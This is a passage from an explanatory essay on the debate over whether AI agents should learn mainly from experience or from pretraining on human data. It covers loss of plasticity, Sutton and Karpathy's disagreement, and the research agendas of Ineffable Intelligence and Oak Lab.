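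A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks, whereas in *catastrophic forgetting* new learning destroys old knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, attributes the loss of plasticity to training, which gradually uses up the variety of features that a network's random initial weights provide. On this account, an untrained network has an advantage that an experienced one lacks.

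The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network in the usual way but keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Ordinary training then strengthens the new units that prove useful. This preserved the network's ability to learn in their experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues may have met the same problem. The humanoid agent they used as a teacher eventually got worse with continued training, and they suggest loss of capacity as a possible cause. A new network that learned from this teacher did not decline in the same way. It seems that knowledge can sometimes pass safely to a new network when the old one no longer benefits from further training.

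### Newborn zebras and the era of experience

Silver and Sutton want experience to become the main source of AI's knowledge. They think imitating people can make an agent competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones, because human data do not contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose agents that act in the world over months or years, keep learning, and are rewarded according to measurable results. A health assistant's reward, for instance, could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

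Silver became famous for programs such as AlphaZero, which succeeded in simulators with one clear reward. He and Sutton acknowledge that this approach did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Training on human text produced far more general systems. Silver and Sutton hope to combine this generality with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one of its main examples. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that an agent's own experience can greatly outgrow the human data it started with, but no evidence that the agent could have succeeded without that data.

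Sutton is more hostile to language models when speaking alone. In the 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that these models provide a good prior for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior should be an initial belief about what is true or what works, and that a model trained to predict what people write has no goal by which to judge either. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice they become attached to it and lose out to more scalable methods, as in the bitter lesson.

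The objection to language models as priors seems too strong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's first attempts at mathematics came from imitating text, and the reward then established which were right. Imitation gave the model a useful prior before it had any goal in mathematics, because correct answers were already common enough to reinforce.

In the same interview, Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero needed separate training for each game. Sutton replied that its designers had not tried to build one agent for every game, and that the more basic question is whether learning in one state improves behaviour in another. He said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" and that when a system does generalise well, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. *SPIRAL* looks like a counterexample, though Sutton would probably reply that nobody knows everything a language model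 saw in pretraining, so we can't be sure how much the model had to generalise.

Karpathy answers Sutton with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not learn this from scratch in that time by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Animals therefore do not show that learning from a blank slate works. Karpathy argues that AlphaZero does not show it would work in the real world either, because Go is a simple, closed environment. Since nobody is going to rerun evolution, he regards pretraining on internet text as a practical substitute, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

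In early work at OpenAI, Karpathy saw how hard it is for agents to learn without prior knowledge. Around 2016, a project there tried to train agents to use websites with a keyboard and mouse, but they found rewards too rarely to learn. Today's computer-using agents work much better, which Karpathy attributes to their starting from a language model.

Patel challenged the comparison with evolution. A genome is far too small to store a brain's connections, as Zador also argued, so evolution may provide a way of learning more than it provides knowledge. Karpathy largely accepted this and replied that pretraining also develops procedures for learning. The zebra example is strong evidence that animals need a prior, but it doesn't show that text is the best substitute for machines. Machines can also learn without a prior when a simulator makes early failures harmless, as it did for the Gigaflow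 drivers.

Karpathy and Sutton disagree less than it first appears. Karpathy still considers the bitter lesson correct as an ideal, and thinks labs may be paying too little attention to ideas like Sutton's. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects future robots to begin as copies of experienced ones instead of learning everything again, which is very close to reincarnating reinforcement learning. His objection is to systems that get their knowledge from people and then stop learning.

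### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe. Kahn reports that four of its six new cofounders came from Google DeepMind, and that three of those four had worked on AlphaStar. Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, will do the same at Ineffable.

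That experience is relevant because learning without human data did worst in AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing power. These reports concern its money, staff and computers. The evidence for its approach so far comes from its founders' earlier work, mostly in games.

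Sutton's company, Oak Lab, cofounded with Sutton's former student Khurram Javed, concentrates on agents that never stop learning. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines the design. Every part of the agent learns continually, and the agent forms its own abstractions, learns what happens when it acts on them, and plans with the results. To prevent forgetting, each weight has its own *step size*, which sets how far it moves in response to an error:

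new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If two weights have the same gradient and step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves 1,000 times as far. The agent learns the step sizes too, so it can protect weights that store established knowledge while others change quickly. This is meta-learning in roughly Schmidhuber's sense, because the agent improves part of its own learning rule.

Javed accepts pretraining but objects to freezing the weights afterwards. The founders argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no amount of earlier training can cover everything the agent will meet. They apply the same argument to simulators. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and corrected it whenever it differed from reality. Javed would prefer agents to learn their own simulators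 and correct them from experience.

Sutton said that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learns a model and plans with it, but MuZero does this in board games. Javed makes the more careful claim that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself.

Oak Lab's published evidence consists mainly of earlier research such as continual backpropagation, which preserved plasticity in fairly small networks. Sutton describes the rest as "a vision and inklings". Javed doubts that adding the new algorithms to an existing language model would work, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning of its training. The founders therefore expect to train models from scratch with these algorithms, and Javed expects the early results to be worse than those of current systems.
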